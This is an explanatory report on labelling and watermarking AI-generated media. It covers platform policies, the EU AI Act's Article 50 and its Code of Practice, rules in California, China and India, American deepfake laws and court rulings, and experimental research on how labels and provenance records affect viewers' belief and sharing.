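Wrong labels may become more common as platforms start to look for unmarked AI content. YouTube introduced such a system in May 2026, and in August YPulse's *Creators are stressed about incorrect AI content labels* (2026) described complaints from people who pride themselves on not using AI. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platforms' policies, found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let users appeal when human-made work is mislabelled as AI-generated. YouTube now lets creators change the label themselves unless the video came from YouTube's own AI tools or has a Content Credential showing that it is fully AI-generated. This lets creators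 fix mistakes, but it also means that dishonest creators can remove correct labels.

Instagram announced on 2 December 2026 that it would stop recommending realistic AI posts whose creators had not labelled them. The rule covers photorealistic images, which Meta had previously exempted from compulsory labelling, but not minor AI edits, according to Sunnetci (2026), in *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels*. Instagram admits that its systems miss some AI posts and wrongly flag others. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, expects more false positives.

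Someone who removes the marks from a fake may escape the penalty, since it applies only to posts that Instagram detects. If Instagram wrongly flags a genuine picture, the photographer can restore its reach by appealing or by adding an AI label. Because breaking news pictures lose their value within hours, a photographer may be tempted to add the false label rather than wait for the appeal.

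## Laws that require AI-generated content to be marked and labelled

The labels in these audits depended mostly on voluntary promises. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required AI companies, and organisations that use their tools, to mark or label some AI-generated content. California, China and India have their own rules, which also place duties on platforms. Most American states regulate political deepfakes, but federal judges have struck down at least two of these laws for violating freedom of speech.

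### What Article 50 requires

Providers of image, video, audio and text generators must mark the output in a form that software can read and give people a way to detect the mark. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a provider that adds a watermark but offers no way to detect it does not comply. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but regulators will probably follow them.

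The marking method has to be effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, as far as is technically feasible at a reasonable cost. A robust mark survives ordinary edits and deliberate attacks. An interoperable mark lets people check a file whichever company's tool made it. Providers can choose between signed records, watermarks and other methods, and don't have to record a file's complete history.

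Companies outside the EU must comply if they offer a generator there, and so must the makers of free, open-source systems. But Article 50 does not cover a developer who publishes only a model, without a finished product around it, so much of the gap that open-weight models create in watermarking remains.

Standard editing needs no mark, and the Commission's examples include blurring a face and colouring a black-and-white photograph. So a privacy edit like the one to Ro Khanna's football picture would probably not need a mark. A tool that changes a person's skin colour or shows an event that never happened has to mark the result, so the changes to the photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong would need one.

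Deployers must disclose that a deepfake is AI-generated or altered, using a notice that people can see or hear without any software. The provider's hidden mark is not enough, and neither is a notice under layers of menus. Every viewer should get the notice no later than when they first see or hear the deepfake. A notice only at the beginning of a video may not be enough if people are likely to start watching partway through.

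Purely personal, non-professional use is exempt, and the Commission's example is someone who makes a deepfake in a personal capacity and posts it on social media. Ian Weber posted his picture of Nicolás Maduro as an experiment, so he probably would not have had to label it even if Article 50 had applied to him. Creators who regularly earned money from fake footage of the Iran war would have had to label theirs. The exemption spares ordinary people from legal trouble over jokes, but whether a picture was made for personal or professional use does little to predict how many people it will mislead.

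### Art, satire and edited text

Makers of satire and art must also disclose deepfakes, but the rule for them is lighter. If a deepfake is part of an "evidently" artistic, creative, satirical or fictional work, the maker can disclose it in a way that "does not hamper the display or enjoyment of the work", according to the European Commission's *Article 50* page. A film with a digital replica of a dead actor could probably carry the disclosure before the story starts instead of over every scene.

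The Commission interprets "evidently" strictly. An altered picture that places a politician in a humorous scene to criticise a policy can qualify, but a realistic picture of celebrities doing something they never did, with no satirical or fictional purpose, does not. A deepfake that both entertains and informs needs the full label. The Texas ad that shows a synthetic James Talarico writing in a Bible with a crayon would probably need the full label under the EU's approach, because it mixes a joke with an invented speech.

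AI-generated text needs a label if it informs the public about a matter of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. The reviewer must at least check the facts, and checking only the spelling is not enough. If an editor approves an article and an AI system then rewrites part of it, the exception no longer applies. Images, audio and video have no equivalent exception, so a newspaper can't publish an unlabelled deepfake just because an editor approved it.

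### Fines and the grace period

A company that breaks these rules faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two amounts, so a firm with a turnover of €2 million faces a fine of up to €60,000.

The EU adopted a grace period for existing systems, but only for the duty to mark output and make it detectable. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July, six days before Article 50 began to apply. The law gave providers until 2 December 2026 to make generators already on the market comply. Generators launched from 2 August had to comply at once, and deployers got no extra time. Nobody has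 to go back and label deepfakes made before 2 August.

*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reported that the grace period ended on schedule. The ban covers AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Labelling these images does not make them acceptable, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of turnover, more than twice the maximum for breaking the labelling rules.

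### The Code of Practice

Article 50 leaves most of the technical detail open. The EU published a voluntary code on 10 June 2026 to supply that detail, and six independent experts led the drafting, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The code has two sections, one for providers and one for deployers. The Commission has since judged the code adequate, so companies can use it to show that they comply with Article 50.

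Providers that sign the code must normally mark images, video and audio with at least two things, digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark, because neither is reliable enough alone. The code does not name a metadata standard, but IPTC (2026) considers C2PA the only technology that fits the description. Plain text can't carry metadata, so text longer than 200 tokens (words or parts of words) needs only a watermark, and shorter text needs no mark (Freshfields, *EU AI Act Unpacked #33*, 2026).

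When someone edits a marked picture in a signatory's AI tool, the tool must keep the existing metadata where feasible. Signatories must also forbid users to remove the marks. This ban gives the company grounds to close an account, though it will not stop a propagandist.

Signatories also have to offer a detection tool, normally free of charge. A provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge unusually heavy users if the tool is expensive to run, but journalists, fact-checkers and independent researchers always get free access. Statistical detectors could catch content that has lost its marks, but the code leaves them optional on the grounds that they are not mature enough (Slaughter and May, 2026).

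By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together, so that people don't have to try one after another. They could run a shared detector or put a public signpost in each file showing which detector to use. This would help ordinary users more than another checking tool, as long as the companies behind the most misleading content take part.

The code gives deployers a common EU icon in three versions: one for content that AI generated entirely, one for human-made content that AI partly modified, and a basic one to use with the deployer's own wording or an interactive layer. In user tests, people noticed and understood the icon better when it came with a word such as "modified". Deployers can use a different label if it meets the same standards.

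The label must be visible without a click, uncovered, and on screen long enough for people to notice. Deployers should build it into the picture or video unless an equivalent, such as a platform overlay, is available. The Commission's instructions, reproduced in Certifico's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), require it to remain visible after somebody downloads or reshares the file. Audio needs a spoken disclaimer. A notice in a video's description, where auditors found some of the labels on YouTube and Instagram, would not meet these requirements.

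By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed the code, 103 as providers and 219 as deployers, with some signing as both (European Commission, 2026). The providers include OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic and Black Forest Labs, which makes open-weight image generators. xAI, Midjourney and TikTok had not signed. They must still obey Article 50, and regulators expect non-signatories to explain how their own measures compare with the code.

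The deployers include advertising agencies, consultancies and several Lithuanian and Greek news sites. No political party seems to have signed, although a party's deepfakes could matter more to voters than those of almost any other deployer.

### A campaign's deepfake on a social platform

Suppose a political party in an EU country uses a commercial generator to make a realistic video of an opponent promising to close rural hospitals. The opponent never made this promise. The party posts the video on Instagram a week before the election.

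The company behind the generator must mark the file. The party, as the deployer, must add a visible label. The editor who made the video has no separate duty, even if they are a freelancer. If the party had hired an advertising agency and left it to decide whether and how to use AI, the agency would be responsible for the label instead.

A small notice like the one on the Republican video of Talarico might not be enough, because the Commission does not accept notices that viewers can easily overlook. The party could instead use Instagram's labelling tool, if the resulting label is clear.

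Instagram has no duty under Article 50 to label the video or preserve its marks, because it only hosts what the party made. The Commission strongly encourages platforms to do both. The Digital Services Act, a separate EU law, requires very large platforms to assess and reduce risks to elections, and lists prominent labels as one possible measure. It also covers fakes made without AI. However, this general duty is much weaker than a duty to label a particular video.

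A supporter now records the video from a phone screen, crops out the label and posts the copy on a personal account. The supporter has not used an AI system and is not acting professionally, so Article 50 does not require a new label. If the watermark survives, Instagram could detect it and add a label. Otherwise, viewers may see no label, even though both the company and the party obeyed the law. Slaughter and May point out that it is unclear who would be liable if somebody deliberately removed the marks and spread the video.

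If the party had left out the label, the opponent could complain to the national authority, but an investigation would be unlikely to finish within a week. A correct label would not make the video lawful, and the opponent could still rely on national laws that protect a person's image and voice.

### California, China and India

The four approaches differ most in what they require of platforms.

| | Hidden mark in the file | Visible label | Platforms |
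|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Providers must add one | Professional users must label deepfakes | No duty under Article 50 |
| California | Large providers must add one | Providers must offer users the option | Must show provenance data from 2027 |
| China | Providers must add one | Providers and users must label | Must check uploads and label them |
| India | Required where technically feasible | Required | Large platforms must ask uploaders, check and label |

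California's AI Transparency Act, in force since 2 August 2026, covers image, video and audio generators with more than a million monthly users. The provider must offer a free detection tool and can face a penalty of $5,000 per violation for each day it fails to comply. Under a 2025 amendment, from January 2027 large platforms must tell users when a file contains standard provenance data, and must not knowingly strip that data where keeping it is feasible. Auditors had repeatedly found that platforms removed it.

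The amendment also requires cameras and phones first produced for sale in California from January 2028 to give users the option to embed a record of the device and the time of capture. California is the only one of the four to require support for signing genuine pictures as well as marking synthetic ones. If manufacturers sell the same models elsewhere, the benefit will extend well beyond the state.

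China's labelling rules, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require platforms to check the metadata of uploads and word their labels according to the evidence. Platforms must label a file as AI-generated if it carries an AI mark, as possibly AI-generated if only the uploader has declared it, and as suspected AI-generated if it has other traces of AI. Viewers can therefore learn something about how certain the platform is, which they couldn't from a single "AI" label.

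The Chinese rules also apply to ordinary users, who must declare AI content when they post it and may not remove or forge labels. Someone like Weber would have had a clear duty to label his picture. A user can ask a provider for a copy without a visible label, but the provider must keep a record of this for at least six months. Such records could help the authorities trace a person who used AI to mock them.

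India's amended rules took effect on 20 February 2026. Platforms with at least five million registered users in India must ask uploaders whether their content is synthetic and use technical measures to check the answer. The government dropped an earlier proposal for labels covering a tenth of the picture. Platforms now have three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful content after an official order. Speed matters because a false video can do most of its damage in a few hours, but a platform with so little time may remove lawful posts rather than risk losing its legal protection.

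### American laws on political deepfakes

More than 30 American states have passed laws on AI in political advertising. Some ban certain deepfakes for a period before an election, while others allow them with a disclaimer.

The periods when these laws apply vary widely. The Texas ban covers the last 30 days before an election, and Michigan's rules cover the last 90. Minnesota's law applies for 90 days before a party's nominating convention and again once absentee voting starts. Florida requires a disclaimer with fixed wording year-round on certain AI-generated ads meant to harm a candidate. A short period limits speech less, but it leaves campaigns free to spread a deepfake earlier, as happened in Texas.

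Congress has not passed a national rule. In May 2024, a Senate committee approved the Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act, which would ban deceptive AI-generated material about federal candidates, and the AI Transparency in Elections Act, which would require disclaimers. Neither has become law. That September, the Federal Election Commission, which oversees campaign finance, declined to write new rules for AI, taking the view that an existing ban on fraudulently impersonating a candidate or party already applied regardless of the technology used. That ban is much narrower than a disclosure rule and does not cover every invented speech.

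### Free speech and satire

Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, brought the best-known court case. In July 2024 he published a parody campaign ad in which a synthetic version of Kamala Harris's voice made fun of her candidacy. California then passed a law against materially deceptive election content within 120 days of a vote, and Kohls sued. The law allowed parody only with a disclaimer at least as large as the biggest text in the video.

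In October 2024 a federal judge, John Mendez, blocked most of the law. He found that the disclaimer would fill the screen of Kohls's video and drown out its message. He also found the law far too broad because it covered much more than false statements that cause legal harm. He preferred that people answer misleading speech with more speech. In August 2025 he struck the law down. That month he also rejected a related law that required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content, because it conflicted with Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

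A federal judge struck down Hawaii's law in early 2026, after a challenge by the satirical website The Babylon Bee. Minnesota's law survived an early challenge from Kohls and a state legislator on procedural grounds. The courts found that the law did not threaten Kohls's labelled parodies and that the legislator had waited too long to sue.

These rulings leave room for some disclosure rules. In 2024 Mendez left in place a requirement for disclaimers on audio-only material. A short notice that a voice or picture is synthetic interferes much less with a speaker's message than a ban or a disclaimer that fills the screen. But American courts treat a requirement to add a statement as a restriction on speech, so a legislature has to show why the notice is needed and keep it as small as the purpose allows. The EU's lighter rule for satire is easier to defend on this point, although comedians still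 have to disclose something and may feel that this spoils the joke.

Mendez's preference for answering speech with speech fits campaign ads better than breaking news. Talarico had the money, supporters and press attention to reply to invented statements. Levy Armstrong was under arrest when the White House posted its altered picture of her, and corrections to Weber's picture reached few of the people who had seen it.

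### The case for disclosure and its limits

The strongest reason to require disclosure is that viewers often can't tell that a realistic video is synthetic, while the people who made it know and can easily say so. A common rule also protects campaigns that would disclose voluntarily from having to compete with rivals that don't. Most of the AI ads that the Wesleyan Media Project found in 2026 had no disclaimer, so leaving the choice to sponsors has not worked well.

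Dishonest people can ignore the law. Article 50 covers foreign deployers who intend their deepfakes to reach the EU, but a regulator can't easily fine an anonymous account in another country. Marks added by the generator are more useful against dishonest users than labels added by the user, because they don't depend on the user's honesty. They still fail when somebody chooses a generator that doesn't add them. Disclosure laws are therefore likely to work best on companies, parties and other organisations that can be identified and have something to lose.

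Many of those organisations never meant to deceive anyone. Under the Commission's guidelines, an AI-generated picture that makes a product look better than it really is can count as a deepfake, so a café might need to label a picture of its own cake on a menu. Advertisers have long used lighting and glue to make food look better than it is, and a photograph made that way needs no AI label. The Commission says the rule concerns how the picture was made, and laws against misleading advertising deal with the rest. This is consistent, but a small business has to learn which edits require a label, while a large company can pay lawyers to do so.

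### Enforcement so far

China has reported the most enforcement. In February 2026 its internet regulator announced that it had penalised more than 13,000 accounts and removed more than half a million items in a campaign against unlabelled AI content. These figures show that the authorities enforce the rules, but not what share of unlabelled content they catch or how much of the removed content was deceptive.

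The EU has had far less time. The duty to mark output has applied only since 2 December to older generators, which include most of the ones people used this year. National authorities and the Commission's AI Office both enforce Article 50, and anyone can file a complaint.

In the United States, the clearest penalty for a political deepfake came under a law that does not mention AI. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant behind the 2024 robocalls in President Biden's cloned voice, $6 million for falsifying the caller's number. A phone company that carried the calls agreed to pay $1 million. Both penalties came months after the New Hampshire primary. The state also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him on every count in June 2025.

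## Experiments on what labels and provenance records do to viewers' judgement

Laws that require labels are based on the assumption that people can disregard a picture or video once they know AI made it. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) note in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* that this assumption often goes unstated. Experiments support it only in part. Labels usually make people believe fakes a little less, but they also reduce belief in some true claims, and many people who know a video is fake still rely on it.

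### Whether people notice a label

In *Labeling AI-generated media online* (2025), Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues put a small banner below the picture in a simulated social media post. Some participants wrote afterwards that they had missed it at first glance, although they had only one post to look at. People scrolling through a feed probably miss such banners more often. Many focus group participants in *That's another doom I haven't thought about* had never noticed AI labels on platforms that already used them.

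Some experiments make a warning almost impossible to miss. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, displayed the warning alone on the screen for at least five seconds before a video started. They point out that real labels are often subtle and so may work less well. Results like these can indicate how a warning affects people who have read it, but not how it affects everyone who scrolls past it.

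People who do take in a label tend to remember it. Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues (2024) showed 204 people videos of President Biden with labels marking his statements as real or deepfake, then tested their memory, in *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker*. Participants correctly recalled the status of 93.8% of the deepfakes but only 84.2% of the real videos, so even explicit labels did not fully protect real footage from later doubt.

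### Belief in false and true claims

Wittenberg and colleagues ran two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each person saw one post with an AI-generated picture that journalists or fact-checkers had already found misleading. Only some participants saw a label. After an unrelated task, all participants rated how much they believed the post's claim.

In the first experiment, a label with the heading "AI-Generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, enough to move a person from 50th to about 44th place among 100 people ranked from least to most convinced. Every claim in the experiment was misleading, so this small effect was useful, but the experiment could not show what a label does to belief in a true claim.

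*That's another doom* reports a survey of 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Everyone judged 24 posts, which combined true and false claims with AI-generated pictures and real photographs in equal numbers. One group saw no labels, another saw a label on every AI picture, and a third group saw labels with deliberate mistakes.

Participants correctly rejected false claims with AI pictures 84.9% of the time when the pictures were labelled and 82.1% when they were not. But the two groups that saw labels were also less likely to believe true claims with AI pictures. They seem to have treated the label as a sign that the claim was false, instead of considering the claim more carefully. Overall, they were slightly worse than the group that saw no labels at telling true claims from false ones, though the difference was only just statistically significant.

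*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments in which 11,044 people evaluated political news posts. Labels lowered belief in the posts and willingness to share them, even when the claims were true.

In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed headlines to 4,976 people in the United States and Britain to investigate why people distrust labelled content. In their first study, an AI label lowered ratings by 2.66 percentage points, while a "False" label lowered them by 9.33 points. The AI label had about the same effect on true and false headlines, and on headlines written by people and by ChatGPT.

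Readers assumed that AI had written the whole article without supervision. When Altay and Gilardi explained that AI had only improved the style or written a first draft, the label no longer had a significant effect. A similar explanation might have helped the photographers whose lightly edited pictures Instagram marked "Made with AI", if viewers had read it.

The Debrief describes a study of science posts in which an AI label made misinformation seem more credible and correct information seem less credible. Some people apparently expect a machine to get scientific facts right, so they may take the label as a sign that a post is accurate.

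Labels also seem to have little effect on how persuasive arguments are. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,601 Americans about messages on public policy, such as whether colleges should be allowed to pay student athletes. The messages moved participants' views by almost 10 percentage points on average, whether the label named AI or a human expert as the author. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing* that most participants believed the labels. It is reasonable that the labels had little effect, because an argument can be good whoever wrote it. The same reasoning doesn't apply to pictures, because a picture is evidence of an event only if it recorded that event.

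Nearly all these results come from answers people gave after seeing the content. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out that such answers can't show whether a label changes what people see or what they are willing to say. A participant who finds a picture convincing may still rate it as doubtful because the label makes that seem like the correct response.

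### Labels about origin and labels about harm

Origin labels, such as "AI-generated", describe how content was made, while harm labels, such as "Misleading", warn that it could deceive. Wittenberg and colleagues tested both types, separately and together. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan compared two labels. In April 2025, they asked 877 German Instagram users to judge whether the events in simulated posts had happened.

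| Label | Experiment | Change in belief, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-Generated" | Wittenberg and colleagues, October 2023 | −0.14 |
| "False" | same | −0.23 |
| "Manipulated" | same | −0.27 |
| AI-generated and could mislead | Wittenberg and colleagues, December 2023 | −0.34 |
| "AI-generated" | Pawelczyk and colleagues, April 2025 | −0.27 |
| "Misleading" | same | −0.28 |

In the October 2023 American experiment, "Manipulated" worked better than "AI-Generated", but the difference between "False" and "AI-Generated" could have been due to chance. The two German labels worked equally well. However, the text below the German "Misleading" label also said that AI had generated the content, so the experiment compared an origin label with a combined one and didn't test a harm warning alone.

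The choice between origin and harm labels also determines which pictures get a label. A feed might contain a café's AI-generated picture of its cake and the 2015 photograph of the Burj Khalifa in fog, with a false caption saying the tower is on fire. An origin label would go only on the cake picture. A harm label could go on the tower photograph instead, but someone would first have to discover that the photograph was old and the caption false.

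Platforms have strong practical reasons to prefer origin labels, which describe how content was made. Software can read a watermark when a user uploads a file, while a fact-checker may need days to assess a claim. Origin labels are also easier to apply consistently, because a platform does not have to decide which side of a political argument is right. The common EU icon likewise indicates AI involvement, not whether a claim is true. But if people read an origin label as a verdict on the claim, they will be too suspicious of accurate AI-generated content and get no help with misleading content made without AI.

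When fact-checkers have confirmed that a picture is both AI-made and misleading, a label that says both seems the best choice. Wittenberg and colleagues found that each part of the label lowered belief, and that the combined effect was no larger than the sum of their separate effects. They also found that labels mentioning AI were better than labels that only warned about accuracy at helping people understand how the picture was made.

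Neither kind of label shows which part of a picture is fake. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) observes that researchers know less about how to connect a disclosure to the specific regions that AI has altered. This would matter for the photograph of Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest, which showed a real arrest with fake tears. A label on the whole picture could make a viewer doubt the arrest, while a mark on her face would show which part was faked.

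### Sharing and likes

People can doubt a post and still share it. In both of Wittenberg and colleagues' experiments, the "AI-Generated" label had no significant effect on people's stated willingness to share, like or comment. The other three labels in the October 2023 experiment, including "Manipulated" and "False", reduced willingness to share. In the December experiment, the effects on sharing were generally smaller, and many were not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

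People share posts for reasons besides accuracy, such as entertainment. In Altay and Gilardi's first study, people who saw no labels rated the true headlines as much more accurate than the false ones, but were slightly more willing to share the false ones. A label that affects only judgements of accuracy may therefore do little to stop a post from spreading.

Changing a label's design does not seem to help much either. In *Labeling Synthetic Content*, Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues (2025) assigned 911 participants to a control group or one of ten labels that varied in tone, colour and icon, position, and level of detail. All ten labels led participants to think the content was AI-generated or edited, and their design affected how much participants trusted them. None of the labels changed how much participants would engage with the posts, although the study found differences between political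 and entertainment content. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) found that more detailed labels seemed more transparent to users but did not affect engagement.

Surveys may not detect a small change in real behaviour. Sherlock Communications' *How Are Audiences Reacting To AI Content Labels?* describes a study in the Journal of Consumer Research in which TikTok posts with an AI disclosure received about 7% to 8% fewer likes than comparable posts without one. Creators who disclose AI may differ from those who don't in ways the comparison did not account for, but the researchers also tested the effect in eight experiments.

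Fewer likes for deceptive AI posts would be welcome, but many AI posts are not deceptive. Rijsbosch and colleagues point out that lower engagement could also discourage people from disclosing their use of AI. Creators who label their posts would lose likes that they could have kept by hiding the use of AI, unless the platform noticed. Instagram's rule against recommending undisclosed AI posts may partly offset this incentive.

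### Judging a video after a warning

Clark and Lewandowsky made their own deepfakes so that no participant could have seen them before. In their first two experiments, Americans watched what looked like secret footage of a fictional local official, John Carter, admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. Some first read a warning that the video had been "identified and flagged as a deepfake video". Others saw a control version in which noise from a slot machine covered the confession.

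A third experiment, in Britain, used an AI-generated video of a fictional vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. The table shows the share of participants who thought the person was guilty and gave the video as a reason. The bribery figures come from the second experiment, which also tested a general warning that deepfakes exist.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
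| Deepfake of the official | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Real video of the official | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |
| Deepfake of the influencer | 87.5% | not tested | 56.0% |
| Real video of the influencer | 83.3% | not tested | 78.9% |

In the control group for the official, 10.4% thought he was guilty because of the video. Without a warning, the deepfake raised that share by about 76 percentage points, and the specific warning removed about half of the increase. Each group had only 34 to 48 people, so this estimate is rough.

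Disbelief in the warning may explain part of the result, but not all of it. Among participants who saw a warning and agreed that the video was fake, about half still used it to judge the person guilty (54%, 45% and 50% in the three experiments). Someone who gives a fabricated confession no weight should choose "impossible to say", the midpoint of the scale.

Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they cannot rule out another explanation, the fictional setting. Participants knew that the official was invented, so some may have treated the video as part of a story, much as filmgoers judge a character guilty without thinking that the film records a real crime. Viewers of a fake confession by a real politician usually have other information about that politician and may rely on the video less.

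Spearing and colleagues tested a more explicit warning that the content was likely to be false. In each of their two experiments, 1,250 British participants read about a fictional hit-and-run accident, and most then watched a deepfake video of a witness accusing a local politician. The warning made people less sure of his guilt, but they were still more convinced of it than people who had read about the case and seen no video.

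In the second experiment, some participants also heard that the witness had fraud convictions. Together, this information and the warning reduced the video's effect on judgements of guilt by only about half, compared with an unwarned video of a respected doctor. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people dislike leaving a gap in an explanation. Once a viewer knows that an accident happened and has heard one name, that name may remain the best answer they have. If so, a correction that identified the real driver might work better than a warning alone.

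The quality of the fake may matter too. In Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, participants who judged the video fake cited something in the video, such as a visual defect, more often than they cited the warning. The researchers made the deepfakes of the official with face-swapping software in 2022 and 2023. People may find a warning harder to believe when a newer video has no visible defects to confirm it.

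Warnings also led some viewers to discount real footage. When the official's confession was real, the share who judged him guilty because of the video fell from 90% to 66% with a false deepfake warning. The drop was much smaller for the influencer. A mistaken platform label could therefore give a guilty politician the liar's dividend even if the politician denied nothing.

Disclaimers on political deepfakes may leave much of the harm to the target in place. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes experiments with faked speeches by Nancy Pelosi, an American Democrat, and Sybrand Buma, a Dutch Christian Democrat. The videos damaged the politicians' reputations even among viewers who realised they were fake.

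A disclaimer could also hurt the sponsor, since most voters in the political consultants' survey found such fakes unacceptable. Wittenberg and colleagues suggest that labels may change opinions of the person who posted the content, but they measured only reactions to the post. If the label hurts the sponsor more than the fake hurts the target, a disclosure rule would discourage campaigns from using deepfakes, even though labelled deepfakes still influence viewers.

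### What happens to unlabelled pictures

The implied authenticity effect could make a fake that a platform missed look more trustworthy than it would on a platform with no labels. Pawelczyk and colleagues designed their German experiment mainly to measure this effect. Each participant saw six AI-generated or AI-altered pictures and six real news photographs. In the two groups with labels, three of the AI pictures were labelled. Belief in the labelled pictures fell by about 9 points on a scale of 0 to 100. Belief in unlabelled pictures rose by 1.9 points, or 0.057 standard deviations, which is about a fifth of the size of that fall.

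The increase in belief was clearest for real photographs, at 2.4 points. Greater belief in real news photographs is a benefit, especially if warnings about deepfakes have made people too suspicious. For unlabelled AI pictures, the increase was only 1.1 points and could have been due to chance. The experiment gives good evidence that labels affect belief in the pictures around them, but only weak evidence that they make people believe unlabelled fakes.

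If unlabelled AI pictures gained the full 1.9 points, labelling would reduce total belief in AI pictures only if the platform labelled more than about 17% of them. Below that share, the small gains for the many unlabelled pictures would outweigh the 9-point losses for the few labelled ones. In the audits, Instagram's labelling rate rose from just below that share to well above it during 2026. The calculation assumes that unlabelled pictures gain just as much when labels are rare, but viewers who seldom see a label may infer less from its absence.

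More worryingly, *That's another doom* reports that labels made people more inclined to believe false claims illustrated with real photographs. Even a platform with perfect detection would not put an origin label on those photographs, because they are real. Most of the false claims that fact-checkers examine still don't involve AI, so even a small increase in belief in false claims with real photographs could cancel much of the labels' benefit.

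Surprisingly, participants used missing labels as a clue while doubting that the labels were complete. In the group where every AI picture had a label, 67% later thought they had noticed AI pictures without one, though the question may have suggested that answer.

Altay and Gilardi found no significant effect on unlabelled headlines, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out an increase as large as the German one. In their second study, the data were compatible with an increase of up to 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 6, or 2.2% of its length, compared with the German increase of 1.9%. *The Unintended Consequences* also found that partial labelling made unlabelled content seem more authentic, and its much larger sample makes chance a less likely explanation.

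Labelling genuine content might help. Pawelczyk and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Pennycook and colleagues on fact-checking labels for headlines. Warnings on some false headlines increased belief in headlines without a warning, but the effect disappeared when the researchers also added "Verified" labels, which gave viewers less reason to assume that an unlabelled headline had passed a check. For pictures, the closest equivalent to a "Verified" label would be a visible notice based on a camera's provenance record.

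### Showing people a provenance record

*Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng, Ritchie and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of provenance records with 595 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated pictures and videos in an imitation Twitter feed, then rated them again after the researchers added C2PA records they could open.

The records often lowered trust in deceptive items, especially when they showed that somebody had combined material from several sources. Records have an advantage over a simple AI label here, because they let a viewer learn what happened to a picture. But they also made people doubt some honest items. Participants trusted items with incomplete or invalid records less than similar items with complete, valid records.

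An honest newspaper could easily publish a photograph with an incomplete provenance record. Suppose a photographer's camera signs a picture of a flooded street, and an editor crops it in a program that does not support the provenance standard. Another program then signs the finished version without a record of the crop. A notice that the file's history is incomplete would be accurate, but viewers might take it as a warning that the flood did not happen.

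Feng and colleagues conclude that people confuse the credibility of a picture's provenance record with the credibility of the picture itself. If so, a newspaper could be better off deleting the record than publishing it with a gap, since viewers are used to pictures with no record. That would give honest publishers a reason to remove information that could help a careful reader.

Changing the icons and terms made no significant difference. Participants wanted both clearer explanations and a way to judge credibility at a glance, which are hard to provide together. A record with several edits takes time to read, and very few Instagram users open even the short explanation behind an AI label.

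The research team included employees of Adobe and the BBC, both founders of C2PA. They had no obvious reason to exaggerate the problems, so the unfavourable findings are more credible. However, asking the same people to rate each item twice may have encouraged them to change their answers. Few participants in 2023 are likely to have seen provenance records before, and people may interpret them better with practice.

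YouTube now shows the words "Captured with a camera" in a video's description when C2PA data confirms this. Viewers don't have to interpret a full editing history, but the label could still mislead someone who takes it as proof that the caption is true.
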